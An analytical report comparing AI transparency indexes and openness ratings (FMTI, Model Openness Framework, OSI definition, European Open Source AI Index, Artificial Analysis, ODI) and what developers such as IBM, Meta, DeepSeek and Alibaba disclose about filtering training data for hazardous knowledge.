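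Companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive, which would lower their scores no matter who wrote the report. Wan and colleagues test this with six indicators that depend on inherently public material, such as released weights or terms of use, which the index team would find without the company's help. Companies that wrote reports earned an average of 4.6 of the six points, and the others earned 3.5.

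The difference looks modest because every company earned two of the six points, for terms of use and a log of changes to the model. On the other four indicators, companies that wrote reports averaged 2.6 points and those that did not averaged 1.5, a little under 60% as many. On the index as a whole, the companies without reports earned about 46% as many points. This is a rough check, with 13 companies and four indicators, but it suggests that secrecy accounts for a good part of the gap and that the method of reporting widens it.

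### Mistral and Meta

Mistral's and Meta's scores fell the most after 2024. That year, both companies had open flagship models, wrote their own reports, and earned 15 upstream points each.

| | Mistral | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship in 2024 | Mistral 7B, open | Llama 2, open |
| Flagship in 2025 | Medium 3, closed | Llama 4, open |
| Author of the 2025 report | Index team | Meta |
| Upstream points | 15, then 0 | 15, then 7 |
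| All other points | 40, then 18 | 45, then 24 |
| Total | 55, then 18 | 60, then 31 |

Mistral's score fell 37 points for at least three reasons besides any change in its attitude. The first is the switch from an open model to a closed one, which by itself lost Mistral the point for open weights.

The second cause is that Mistral did not write a report in 2025. The team searched public sources and found nothing that earned an upstream point. The AI agent that repeated the search found no additional upstream information about Medium 3, though it did find additional material on 12 indicators about how Mistral distributes the model and governs its use. The zero therefore probably reflects what Mistral had published, but Mistral might well have disclosed more in a report of its own.

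The third cause is new indicators. Mistral earned seven of its 15 upstream points in 2024 by saying that it used no outside data workers. The 2025 edition has only three indicators on data that people write for the developer, so the same statement could have earned at most three points.

Anthropic also stopped writing its own report, but its score fell only from 51 to 46, so the lack of a company-prepared report is evidently not enough to explain a fall of 37 points. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had a closed flagship in both years and its staff discussed the 2025 scores with the index team at length.

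Most of these explanations don't apply to Meta, whose flagship stayed open and which wrote its own report in both years. The new indicators may have lowered its score, as they may have for every developer, but Meta also published less about its newer model. It released a long technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. The Llama 2 report listed the categories of request the model should handle with care: crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Meta published nothing similar for Llama 4. It also lost points on the indicators for the instructions given to people creating data and for the stages and objectives of training.

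Mistral's score fell more than Meta's, and nearly all of the difference is in the upstream indicators, where a company gains most by writing its own report. On the other indicators, Mistral lost 22 points and Meta lost 21. Mistral's much lower total is therefore weak evidence that it became more secretive than Meta did. Meta's smaller fall is better evidence that an open-weight developer really became less transparent.

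### Information that companies stopped publishing

The most direct evidence of a retreat is in companies' own disclosures from different years. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its flagship model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure. It also stopped disclosing the computing and energy used in training and the resulting carbon emissions. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta had earlier said that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, 7.38 million, but not the number of chips.

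In these cases, a company disclosed less about a new model than about its older ones, and the facts about the older models remain public. Meta did still report that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. None of the other largest US technology firms gave any information about environmental impact.

Wan and colleagues write that copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and that companies may also limit disclosure because they regard their investment in computing as a competitive advantage. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit. It responded to 27 of the index's 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google declined to answer 30 and sometimes gave specific reasons. For questions about training data, it cited the risk of data poisoning, in which attackers plant text for a developer to collect.

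The risk of poisoning gives developers some reason not to name the sites they use, since an attacker who knows the sites knows where to plant text. It is a weaker reason to withhold a dataset's size or mix of languages, and it doesn't explain why companies facing similar pressures disclose such different amounts. IBM earned all 34 upstream points in 2025, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices are a core factor in how much it discloses.

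IBM may have had less to protect than companies competing to build the most capable model. It said Granite 3 8B, a fairly small model, cost about $10 million in total. Data processing accounted for $4 million of that, twice as much as the final pretraining run. Writer was the only other company to say what its model cost.

Wan and colleagues expect the European Union's requirement to publish summaries of training data to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards. Meta turned to closed models in 2026. If the index evaluates one of them as Meta's next flagship, comparing its score with Llama 4's will be as hard as comparing Mistral Medium 3's with Mistral 7B's.

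## What developers' own reports say about their filters

The 2025 index awards each of its three processing points based on a few sentences about what the developer does to its data, why and how. Stanford published those sentences, so anyone can see which filters earned the points. IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral differ widely in what they state, from an eight-step pipeline to a refusal to discuss the subject, but none says it removed knowledge about weapons.

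According to Stanford CRFM (2025), IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta submitted their own reports, while the index team prepared those for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. An empty answer in a company's own report therefore comes from a company that was asked the question, while one in a report by the index team means that the team searched the company's public documents and found nothing useful.

Several developers also remove text for copyright or licensing reasons. This is closest to removing illegal material but doesn't exactly fit any of the five kinds of filter, so it appears separately here as copyright.

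### IBM's eight steps

IBM earned all 20 points for data with Granite 3.3. The company lists eight processing steps in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* and gives a purpose and a technique for each.

| Step | What IBM does | How | Kind of filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removes computer code without a permissive licence | Compares it with a list of licences | Copyright |
| 2 | Removes pages from sites known for pirated or harmful content | Compares web addresses with a blocklist | Copyright, and "harmful" content that IBM does not define |
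| 3 | Extracts the text from web pages and PDFs | Standard extraction tools | Quality |
| 4 | Keeps 12 languages | A language classifier | Quality |
| 5 | Removes duplicates | Matches identical documents, then very similar ones | Quality |
| 6 | Removes hate, abuse and profanity, and malware (malicious software) | Classifiers for hate, abuse and profanity | Toxicity, and malware |
| 7 | Removes badly written or badly formatted documents | Rules, such as a limit of 90% bullet points, and a model trained on good documents | Quality |
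| 8 | Scores and filters examples of instructions and answers | Another language model grades them | Quality |

The virology article about airborne bird flu would probably pass all eight steps. Step 1 applies only to code, and a scientific journal is unlikely to be on a blocklist of pirate sites. The article is in English, its tone is calm, and a model trained to recognise good documents would probably rate it highly. IBM estimates that education and science make up 7% of the documents in its main datasets and health another 6%, so the data includes material of this general kind.

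IBM uses the word "harmful" twice, but neither use seems to refer to a hazard filter. The blocklist in step 2 excludes whole sites. It could exclude a forum where people swap bomb recipes, if someone had listed the forum, but it could not remove one dangerous article from a respectable journal. Step 6 is meant to remove "potentially toxic or harmful content", but the only classifiers IBM names for it detect hate, abuse and profanity.

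IBM's malware filter comes closer to hazard filtering, because a model trained on malicious programs might learn to write them, and removing the programs takes away some of that dangerous knowledge. The only method IBM names for this is the open-source toolkit it uses to run most of the pipeline, but the raters still gave it the technique point.

IBM has also described its filters outside the index's template, in *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, an IBM Research article celebrating the company's score of 95. IBM says it filtered its pretraining data for hate speech, profanity, bias and pirated content. Its researchers also avoided sites hosted outside the US and the EU, where they find misleading information harder to identify, and they can check new sources against a list of state-backed disinformation sites. IBM has about 80 written policies on sensitive topics, and it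 generates questions and answers from them to teach the model how to respond. This happens after pretraining, so it doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

A company that had removed weapons knowledge from its training data would advertise it in an article like this. IBM doesn't mention doing so, which is some evidence that it has no such filter. This is better evidence than the lack of any mention in the index, because the index has no question about such filters.

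Even IBM's list of eight steps omits some of the filtering its data went through. None of the steps removes personal data, but one of IBM's five largest public sources is StarCoderData, in which BigCode had already masked names, email addresses and passwords when preparing it for its StarCoder model. Data that a developer takes from others may already be filtered, and the index covers only the developer's own processing.

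IBM makes its filtering easier for outsiders to check than the other five companies do. It has published its toolkit and the recipe for GneissWeb, the web dataset of about 10 trillion tokens at the core of Granite. Someone with enough computing power could rebuild that dataset and look at what the filters let through. This is a step towards assurance about the filters IBM has, but IBM doesn't mention a hazard filter.

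### What IBM's auditor was there to check

IBM was the only one of the six developers to earn the point for outside access to the data. To earn it, a developer must name a third party that has access and is financially independent of the developer. Stanford CRFM lists two organisations with access to IBM's data, Red Hat and Schellman. Red Hat is an IBM subsidiary, so the point depends on Schellman, an auditing firm that had access as part of an audit for ISO 42001 certification.

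ISO 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. To earn a certificate, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and keep reviewing how well its policies and procedures work. The standard includes controls on the source, quality and preparation of data, but it doesn't require any particular subject to be left out. The organisation decides which controls it needs based on its own risk assessment, and the auditor checks that its procedures meet the standard and that people follow them.

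IBM doesn't state how much of the data Schellman examined or what the firm concluded about any particular filter. If the auditors had confirmed that the profanity classifier ran on every file, readers would no longer have to rely on IBM's own claim that it did. But the auditors would still have had no reason to look for virology, because IBM lists no procedure for removing it.

The auditor of Larkfield, an invented company, also had confidential access to the data, but reran the hazard filter and tested the model on virology. The index awards the same point for either kind of access.

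The records for a more useful audit may already exist. Petros Zerfos, who leads data engineering for IBM's generative models, told IBM Research that the company tracks the exact documents it trains on and records most of what it discards. An auditor with both sets of records could search them for dangerous documents and work out how many were kept rather than discarded.

### Meta and DeepSeek, with five points each

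Meta and DeepSeek each earned 5 of the 20 points for data in 2025. They earned only one of those points for the same disclosure, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* and the equivalent report for Meta.

| Data indicator | Meta, Llama 4 | DeepSeek, R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of acquiring data | 1 | 0 |
| Web crawler and opt-out | 1 | 0 |
| Data from the developer's own users | 1 | 0 |
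| Notice to those users | 1 | 0 |
| Sources of synthetic data | 0 | 1 |
| Purpose of synthetic data | 0 | 1 |
| Processing methods | 0 | 1 |
| Purpose of processing | 0 | 1 |
| Size of the data | 1 | 1 |
| The other eleven, including processing techniques | 0 | 0 |

Meta earns most of its points for explaining how it gathers data. It names its crawler, tells site owners how to block it, and acknowledges that it trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its chatbot. Stanford CRFM records "Not disclosed" for all three questions about how Meta processes that data.

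DeepSeek is vague about where its training data comes from but gives more detail about what it removes. It says that the model underlying R1 learned from web pages and e-books, but the raters couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had crawled these itself or taken them from existing datasets. Stanford CRFM quotes DeepSeek as saying that it automatically filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement. DeepSeek also says that it excludes credit card and identification numbers, tries to screen out other personal information, and uses algorithms and human reviewers to find statistical biases.

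These filters cover toxicity, quality, copyright and personal data. Violence is the only listed item that might extend to weapons. A filter for violent text would plausibly remove a gleeful account of a bombing, and perhaps some instructions for making the bomb, but the virology article contains no violence. DeepSeek doesn't define "violence", and it did not get the third processing point because it doesn't explain how any of the filters work. The passage doesn't name a particular model, so it may not describe R1's data closely.

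Meta and DeepSeek rank next to each other by data score, but they disclose different things. DeepSeek has disclosed something about its filters, while Meta has disclosed nothing. However, Meta has said clearly whether it trains on its users' conversations, which DeepSeek has not done.

DeepSeek doesn't necessarily filter more than Meta, which may run a stricter filter that it chose not to describe. DeepSeek's list may cover all of its filtering or very little of it. Because Meta wrote its own report, its three empty answers are good evidence that it didn't want to discuss its data processing, but we can't infer much from them about the processing itself.

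### Toxic, unsafe and high-risk

AI21 Labs earned two of the three processing points for its Jamba 1.6 model. The company describes a pipeline of selection, curation, filtering, augmentation and ingestion in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*. The filtering stage removes low-quality and toxic data and avoids websites whose robots files indicate personal or copyrighted material. The company missed the third point because it doesn't describe its techniques.

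Parts of this account are unclear. Websites use a robots file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, and the file doesn't normally flag personal data or copyright. AI21 Labs may mean that it skips sites that turn crawlers away, which would remove some personal and copyrighted text by accident and leave the rest. The company also says that outside organisations take part in the filtering stage to provide review and validation, but elsewhere in the report it says that no third party has direct access to the data. Both could be true if, for instance, the outsiders see only samples or advise on methods. Still, the claim of outside review gives little assurance, since AI21 Labs doesn't name the organisations or say what they checked.

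AI21 Labs also lists all six purposes that the index's form gives as examples, in similar words, and adds very little. Its answers about synthetic data and notices to users are close to the form's samples too. The answers could still be true, but the similarities suggest that AI21 Labs followed the form in choosing which filters to mention. It may have mentioned toxicity and left out hazards as much because of the template as because of what its pipeline filters.

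*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) had warned of something like this two years earlier. It argued that companies could fill in such a scorecard by assigning enough staff to it, whatever their actual practices. AI21 Labs is a mild case because it did disclose real information on other subjects, such as the salaries of the people who label its data.

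Alibaba earned no points for data processing on Qwen 3, although it comes closest to claiming a hazard filter. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, the company labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of pretraining data for educational value, field, domain and "safety", and used the labels to filter and mix the data. It doesn't define safety. The raters objected that Alibaba hadn't described its specific methods or how it processed ordinary pretraining text.

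The raters applied the standard for the methods point unevenly. Developers must describe every method to earn it, but DeepSeek earned it with a passage that doesn't mention removing duplicates, a step nearly all developers take. Alibaba earned nothing for a longer passage on how it reads text from PDFs, generates synthetic text and labels the results. The difference seems to be that DeepSeek listed what it removes. A developer that earned the point may therefore have used steps it didn't report.

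Alibaba has since described its filtering more explicitly. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen/Wan* (2026), which covers Qwen and the company's image and video models, says that safety labels are used in pretraining to filter out "high-risk data at the source". It also says that automated screening and human reviewers remove harmful or sensitive content, and that other measures reduce personal information.

"High-risk data" could mean biology that would help someone build a weapon, but it could also mean pornography or text that might get the company into trouble with regulators. The rest of the statement suggests the second, broader meaning, since Alibaba says the cleaning is meant to help the model counteract bias and become fairer, which has nothing to do with weapons. Still, this is the only statement from the six companies whose plain wording could describe a hazard filter. By the standard the raters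 applied to DeepSeek, it would probably have earned Alibaba two processing points, even if the filters had not changed.

Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives no details about Mistral's filters. In it, the index team quotes the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The team scored Medium 3, a closed model, but according to the help page, Mistral also keeps the datasets behind its open models private, so people who download those models know no more about the filters than people who pay for the closed ones. Mistral has since departed from this policy at least once, by publishing a *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 3B, a small model.

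### What the older filtration point rewarded

In 2024 IBM earned the earlier editions' point for harmful data filtration by describing a filter rather than by saying that it had none. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) cites the section of IBM's technical report on filtering out hate, abuse and profanity. The same kind of filter appears as step 6 a year later.

BigCode also earned the point for describing a filter, though its filter was quite different. Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024) describes the filter only as removing some malicious code that ClamAV, an antivirus program, had detected on Hugging Face's platform. ClamAV can recognise malicious files, but it wouldn't catch a forum post explaining how to write one. This is arguably a light hazard filter for a model that writes code, but the description doesn't give a purpose, and BigCode may have only wanted to protect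 people who download the dataset.

BigCode documented its work on personal data in much more detail. It paid 1,399 crowdworkers in 35 countries a total of $39,000 to mark names, passwords and other private details in 12,000 samples of code. It trained a detection model on the results, used it to mask such details throughout the training data, and published figures on the model's performance. Outsiders can search or download the data to see what is left. Assurance about a hazard filter would require similar evidence: a definition of the target, labelled examples, an error rate and data to check. BigCode received the point for personal information for this masking, and the point for harmful data filtration for its sentence about ClamAV. Its account of the crowdworkers also helped it earn the points for data labour.

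Meta wrote in its Llama 2 technical report that it left out certain sites with a lot of personal information but did no additional filtering, partly so that the model would be better at tasks such as detecting hate speech. This statement satisfies the old award rule. Taken literally, it also means that Meta used no hazard filter, so it is more useful to someone worried about weapons than most of the filter descriptions above.

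BLOOMZ apparently earned the filtration point in 2023 too, since the four points it missed on data seem to have been for other subjects. BigScience could have earned the point either by describing a filter or by saying that it didn't use one, so a reader has to check the documents to find out which it did.

Lambert and three co-authors, all involved in BLOOMZ or affiliated with institutions that were, disputed the model's score of 53 and rescored it at 87. They complained that the raters had marked data details as missing when the model card linked to them, and had overlooked a statement in the BLOOMZ paper about who owned the computers. The critics had a stake in the result, and 34 points is a large correction, some of which comes from disagreement over what standards a research project should have to meet. But the complaint about overlooked documents is specific enough to take seriously,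 and it means that a zero can result from raters missing a disclosure as well as from a developer not making one.

### Not stated and not done

A developer that doesn't mention a hazard filter may not have one. It may also have one but not report it separately, either for security reasons, because the form had no question about it, or because the developer included it under a term such as "safety".

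Security is a weak reason for complete silence, because a developer can say that it has a hazard filter without explaining how to get around it, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models. When the index began, Rishi Bommasani, who led it, said that disclosure shouldn't risk helping people misuse models, and Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that some indicators accept a good justification in place of the information. The 2025 rules for the processing points contain no such exception.

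The more a developer discloses about its data pipeline, the more its silence about a hazard filter suggests that it doesn't have one. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of developers have a hazard filter, and that 80% of those with a filter would mention it if they described their pipeline in detail. Out of 100 developers that give detailed descriptions, 20 would have a filter and 16 of those would mention it. Of the 84 that didn't mention one, only 4 would have it, or about 5%. If a developer never discusses its data, the estimate stays at 20%.

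On these invented numbers, IBM is less likely than Mistral to have a hazard filter, despite scoring 95 to Mistral's 18. The real figures could be different, and other facts about the companies might outweigh this one. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because a developer's silence about hazards is stronger evidence that it has no hazard filter when it is open about everything else.

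In the table, "not stated" means the developer does not clearly claim to have removed weapons-related knowledge. Only Llama 2 has a statement that amounts to "not done".

| Developer and model | Data points, 2025 (of 20) | Processing points, 2025 (of 3) | Filters stated | Hazard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 20 | 3 | Quality, toxicity, copyright, malware, blocked sites | Not stated |
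| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 13 | 2 | Quality, toxicity, personal data, copyright | Not stated |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 5 | 2 | Quality (spam), toxicity, personal data, copyright | Not stated |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 5 | 0 | None | Not stated |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 3 | 0 | "Safety" labels; in 2026, also personal data and harmful, sensitive or "high-risk" content | Not stated, unless "high-risk" includes it |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0 | 0 | None | Not stated |
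| BigCode, StarCoder | Not scored | Not scored | Quality, personal data, some malware | Not stated, apart from malware |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Not scored | Not scored | Personal data, by leaving out certain sites | Not done, if "no additional filtering" is literal |

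## Ratings that check which data, code and weights are released

IBM earned all 20 of the FMTI's points for data largely by describing its data. Several other ratings check whether the data, code and weights are released, and tend to give less credit for a description. They aren't limited to companies, so they can score AI2, which publishes its training data but has never had an FMTI score. They can also score BigScience's BLOOM on what the project itself released. People can check many of the results by trying to download the files.

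### What each rating asks for

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a model release into 17 components, such as the weights, the training code and the training datasets. It assigns each model a class based on which components the developer releases, and each class requires all the components required by the class below it.

| Class | Data components | Main other components |
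|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model (lowest) | A data card | Model design, final weights, technical report, test results, model card |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the data used to test the model | Also the code for training, running and testing the model |
| I, Open Science (highest) | Also the training datasets and the code that prepared them | Also a research paper and copies of the weights from during training |

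A data card is a short document about what a dataset contains and how its makers collected it. The *Model Openness Tool* from LF AI, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts the framework, determines a model's class. It accepts a model card instead of a data card if the model card covers the data. A developer can therefore reach Class III or Class II while publishing only a few paragraphs about its training data.

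Under the framework, if a developer leaves out one required component, the model drops to a lower class or gets no class. Each component also needs an open licence, one that lets people use, study, change and share it for any purpose. White and colleagues make an exception for datasets, which can have any licence or none. Developers classify their own models, and anyone can file a dispute over a classification.

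The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI sets a single pass mark. It requires the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that developers must share any data that others may freely copy and pass on, and must say where to get data that is public or for sale. If they can't share data, as with medical records, they must describe it in enough detail that a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

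A model can therefore pass even if some of its training data stays private. The Initiative argues that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields such as medicine. Critics reply that without full access, a system is harder to reproduce and less secure.

A small team at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintains the European Open Source AI Index, which treats openness as a matter of degree. Five of its criteria cover the release of the training code and of the data and weights for both the base model and the finished one. Six cover documentation, and the rest cover access and licences. A 2024 forerunner of the index scored each of 14 characteristics as 1 (open), 0.5 (partly open) or 0 (closed). According to *How Open Are Open Models?*, AI2's OLMo came first, with 12 characteristics open and one partly open. It lost marks for lacking a peer-reviewed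 paper, which counted as much as the pretraining data.

According to *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), the current index counts a model as having open data if its developer discloses only one of four things: the sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. Blankvoort concedes that such a model may still lack the details a particular reader needs.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, awards up to 18 points and rescales the total to 100. Six points are for access to the weights and their licence, six for data, and six for methods and code. The data points are an average of separate scores for pretraining and post-training. Half of them depend on the licence and half on access, which has a four-step scale for pretraining data:

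| Score | What the developer has disclosed or released |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or general remarks without specific sources |
| 1 | Some details, such as dataset names, the filtering approach and how much text came from each source |
| 2 | Full details of all sources, and more than a trillion tokens of the data |
| 3 | All the data needed to produce the final model |

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, runs the AI Data Transparency Index, which grades documentation and so is closer to the FMTI. It rates developers as low, medium or high on seven dimensions, including data sources, processing, and checks for copyrighted or personal data. Of the 22 model providers it first assessed, five rated high overall, six medium and eleven low.

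### How the developers compare

| Model | Open Source Initiative's test | European index, August 2026 (of 123) | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2's OLMo | Passed | 4th (Olmo 3) | 89, joint first (Olmo 3) |
| BigScience's BLOOM | Would probably pass with a different licence | 3rd (BLOOMZ) | Not in the top 15 |
| IBM's Granite | Not among the models named | 71st (Granite 4.0) | Not in the top 15 |
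| Meta's Llama | Failed (Llama 2) | 86th (Llama 4) | Not in the top 15; 1 of 3 for access to pretraining data (Llama 3.3) |
| Mistral's models | Failed (Mixtral) | 96th (Mistral Large 3) | Not in the top 15; 0 of 3 for access to pretraining data (Magistral Small) |

Models' positions in the European Open Source AI Index are approximate. The index appears to list models from most to least open, but many runs of names are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests ties.

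OLMo does well under every method. Artificial Analysis gives Olmo 3 16 of 18 points, a score it shares with 13 other models from three developers. It lost the other two points because the licence for its data requires users to credit AI2. Olmo 3 also appears to have most of what Class I of the Model Openness Framework requires, including the training data and code. No model had reached Class I by June 2024, according to *Linux Foundation tool reveals the truth about "open" AI models* (Fay, 2024).

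BLOOM's result depends much more on the method. The further-trained version, BLOOMZ, is third of 123 in the European index, but White and colleagues give BLOOM no class because they don't count it as open. They object to its licence, a responsible AI licence (RAIL), which allows most uses but forbids a list of harmful ones. The Open Source Initiative's definition also rules out RAILs because it requires permission to use a model for any purpose, as Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* points out.

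A developer whose licence forbids people to build weapons with its model would therefore fail both tests, even if it had published every document it trained on. This is a smaller loss for safety than it may seem, because a licence is unlikely to stop someone planning an attack. The restriction also doesn't affect how well outsiders can inspect the training data, so BLOOM's position in the European index is more useful for judging that.

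Llama's licence also has restrictions that White and colleagues don't accept, but Meta releases much less than BigScience did. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the weights are almost the only open part of Llama and are "the most inscrutable component". The index also criticised Mistral for releasing Mistral Large 3 without its data, noting that the company had recently signed an Open Source Initiative letter calling open data a European value.

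The Open Source Initiative's results are the weakest evidence in the table because they come from volunteers who were trying out the definition, and they cover models that are now old. *Initial Report on Definition Validation* describes early review groups, including those for BLOOM and Llama 2, that combined outside volunteers with people who had built the systems. The Initiative says the results are not certifications and that it won't review individual systems in future.

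A pass can also become outdated. EleutherAI's Pythia model passed the same test, but its training dataset later became hard to obtain. By the time of a discussion on the Initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, people were getting copies through file-sharing networks.

Pythia also did well in the AI Data Transparency Index. Two researchers at ODI later graded DeepSeek's R1 and placed it far behind Pythia, with a low rating on six of the seven dimensions. R1 rated medium on the other dimension, processing, because DeepSeek had summarised its pre-processing and post-training in some detail. Later that year, the FMTI raters similarly gave R1 most of the points for data processing but few of the other points for data. The two indexes use different criteria, so their agreement makes it more likely that DeepSeek explains its data processing better than its data sources.

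### IBM Granite under two ratings

IBM's web page *Granite trust, safety and security* reports that Granite ranks first in the FMTI and qualifies for Class III of the Model Openness Framework. IBM fairly calls Class III an achievement that many model providers haven't matched, since models with restrictive licences get no class, but Class III is the lowest of the three classes.

| What IBM did | FMTI, 2025 | Model Openness Framework |
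|---|---|---|
| Described the data's size, languages and subjects | 3 points | Part of the data card, for Class III |
| Described eight processing steps | 3 points | Part of the data card; Class I needs the code |
| Stated that it doesn't train on prompts from watsonx, its AI platform for businesses | 1 point | Not a component |
| Gave an outside auditor access to the data | 1 point | Not a component |
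| Released the weights under an open licence | 1 point | Needed for any class |
| Kept some training datasets internal | No points lost | Rules out Class I |

The last row comes from the European Open Source AI Index's *Granite*, which lists the training data for Granite 4.0 as a mix of available and internal datasets. The FMTI scored an earlier version, Granite 3.3, so the comparison is slightly inexact.

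The FMTI adds up many separate disclosures, and a developer can earn nearly all of them by explaining itself thoroughly. In the Model Openness Framework, an explanation can't replace a missing component. IBM could therefore receive both a 95 on the FMTI and a Class III rating under the framework, because it has described its data very well but published only some of it.

If IBM published the rest of Granite's training data, anyone who wanted to search it for dangerous documents would benefit greatly, but neither rating would necessarily change. IBM already has every FMTI point for data. Granite would stay in Class III as long as it lacked any Class II component, such as the training code, because datasets count only towards Class I.

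Arnaud Le Hors, an IBM engineer, helped to write the framework and co-chairs the group responsible for it, so it is unlikely to be biased against IBM. Le Hors (2026) says in *MOT* that Class III lets people use and adapt a model, while Class I lets them analyse and audit it from end to end. Granite's class is enough for most of IBM's customers, who want to build products, but not for someone checking a hazard filter.

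The European index reverses an even larger gap in FMTI scores. It ranks DeepSeek's R1 66th, a few places above Granite 4.0, although R1 scored 32 in the FMTI and Granite 3.3 scored 95. The difference in the European index is too small to mean much. But one form of disclosure is enough for the index's data criterion, so most of the detail that put IBM at the top of the FMTI can't raise Granite's position.

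### Credit for filtering

None of these ratings appears to have a criterion about hazardous knowledge. Filtering counts only as part of how a developer prepared its data, which affects the score more in some ratings than in others.

The Open Source Initiative is the strictest, requiring developers to disclose their "data processing and filtering methodologies" and publish their filtering code. Its checklist, based on the components of the Model Openness Framework, also lists data preparation code as required. The framework itself requires that code only for Class I, although a data card should explain how the developer prepared the data. For Artificial Analysis, the filtering approach is one example of the details that earn a developer 1 out of 3 for data access. The AI Data Transparency Index covers filtering under processing, and the content checks that ODI mentions are for copyrighted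 and personal material.

A hazard filter could raise a developer's score only if the developer described it. The effect would be largest in the European index, where describing the filtering method is enough to satisfy the data criterion, whether the filter removes hazardous material or spam.

Removing hazardous material has no direct effect on any of the ratings. A developer that publishes its full training dataset would get the same marks for data whether it kept the virology article about airborne bird flu or removed it before training. If the article was removed, it was never part of the training data, so the published dataset is still complete.

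The data scores are a poor guide to hazard filtering. OpenAI states that it used a hazard filter on gpt-oss-120b, but Artificial Analysis gives the model 0 of 3 for access to pretraining data because OpenAI doesn't name its sources. Olmo 3, whose filters mostly remove spam, duplicates and poor writing, gets 3 of 3. Both scores are correct under the index's rules, but someone who used them to guess which developer had filtered for hazards would probably choose the wrong one.

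### Publishing data and withholding hazards

Openness and hazard filtering could still conflict. A developer that filters out hazardous documents may not want to publish those documents, the filter itself, or some of the remaining training data, which may include dangerous documents that the filter missed.

A developer's ratings depend on which of these it withholds. Suppose that Ashdown, the invented company with a weapons filter, otherwise releases as much as AI2 does. The table applies the written rules to Ashdown, but real raters might decide differently.

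| What Ashdown withholds | Model Openness Framework | Open Source Initiative's definition | Artificial Analysis, access to pretraining data (of 3) | European index, base model data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the removed documents | Class I | Pass | 3 | Satisfied |
| The removed documents and the filter | Class II | Fail | 3 | Satisfied |
| The removed documents and a sensitive part of the training data | Class I or II | Pass, if that part counts as unshareable | 2 | Satisfied |
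| The removed documents and all the pretraining data | Probably Class II | Probably fail | 1 | Satisfied |

Withholding the removed documents doesn't lower Ashdown's rating, so the rating and hazard filtering don't conflict in the most obvious way. White and colleagues recommend, but do not require, publishing the data from both before and after processing, and the earlier version would include the removed documents.

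If Ashdown publishes its filtering code and says that its data came from Common Crawl, anyone with enough computing power can run the code on the same pages and keep the documents it rejects. Following the rules would therefore give other people a way to collect the dangerous documents, even though the rules don't require Ashdown to publish them.

How much this would help an attacker depends on the filter. A broad filter, such as O'Brien and colleagues' stricter one, would reject a huge number of documents, mostly about ordinary biology. A classifier that scores each document for danger would be more useful to an attacker, who could sort the rejected documents by score and read the highest-scoring ones first. Even then, the documents would already have been on the public web.

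The Open Source Initiative's definition makes no exception for sensitive filters. Developers may withhold data they can't share, but they must release code that fully specifies how they filtered it. Publishing the program without its keyword list would probably not meet the definition. The Initiative says that its definition doesn't stop developers from following principles of responsible AI, but a developer with good reasons to keep a filter secret still has to choose between secrecy and the open source label.

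The allowance for sensitive data is more generous, but it's unclear whether it covers dangerous material. The Initiative accepts "explainable reasons" for not sharing data, and its examples are privacy, copyright and the protection of Indigenous knowledge. The risk of helping someone build a weapon could also fit that wording. White and colleagues say that developers must provide the datasets but should document any limits on sharing "due to privacy or sensitivity". They don't explain whether a developer that documents such a limit can still reach Class I.

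Artificial Analysis's scoring rules make no allowance for safety, but a developer that withheld dangerous data would lose few points. AI2's Olmo 3 has 16 of 18 points. If AI2 withheld a dangerous part of the pretraining data, described it fully and still released more than a trillion tokens, its access score for pretraining data would fall from 3 to 2. The index averages this score with the one for post-training data, so the total would fall by half a point to 15.5, and the published score would fall from 89 to 86 out of 100. By comparison, AI2 already loses 11 points out of 100 because its data licence requires credit.

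Ratings that use classes or a pass mark are stricter. A developer that released everything except its filter would fail the Open Source Initiative's test, as Meta's Llama 2 did, even though Meta released far less.

That result is backwards for assurance, because anyone with the filtered dataset can search it for dangerous documents the filter missed, even without knowing how the filter works. Access to the filter alone doesn't show whether the developer ran it on all the data. Artificial Analysis's rule for data suits assurance better, since it gives full marks for access to the training data, whether or not the developer publishes the filter.

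Publishing the filtered data risks exposing whatever the filter missed. If AI2 withheld its pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs, it would probably lose any claim to Class I, and its Artificial Analysis score would fall from 89 to about 81.

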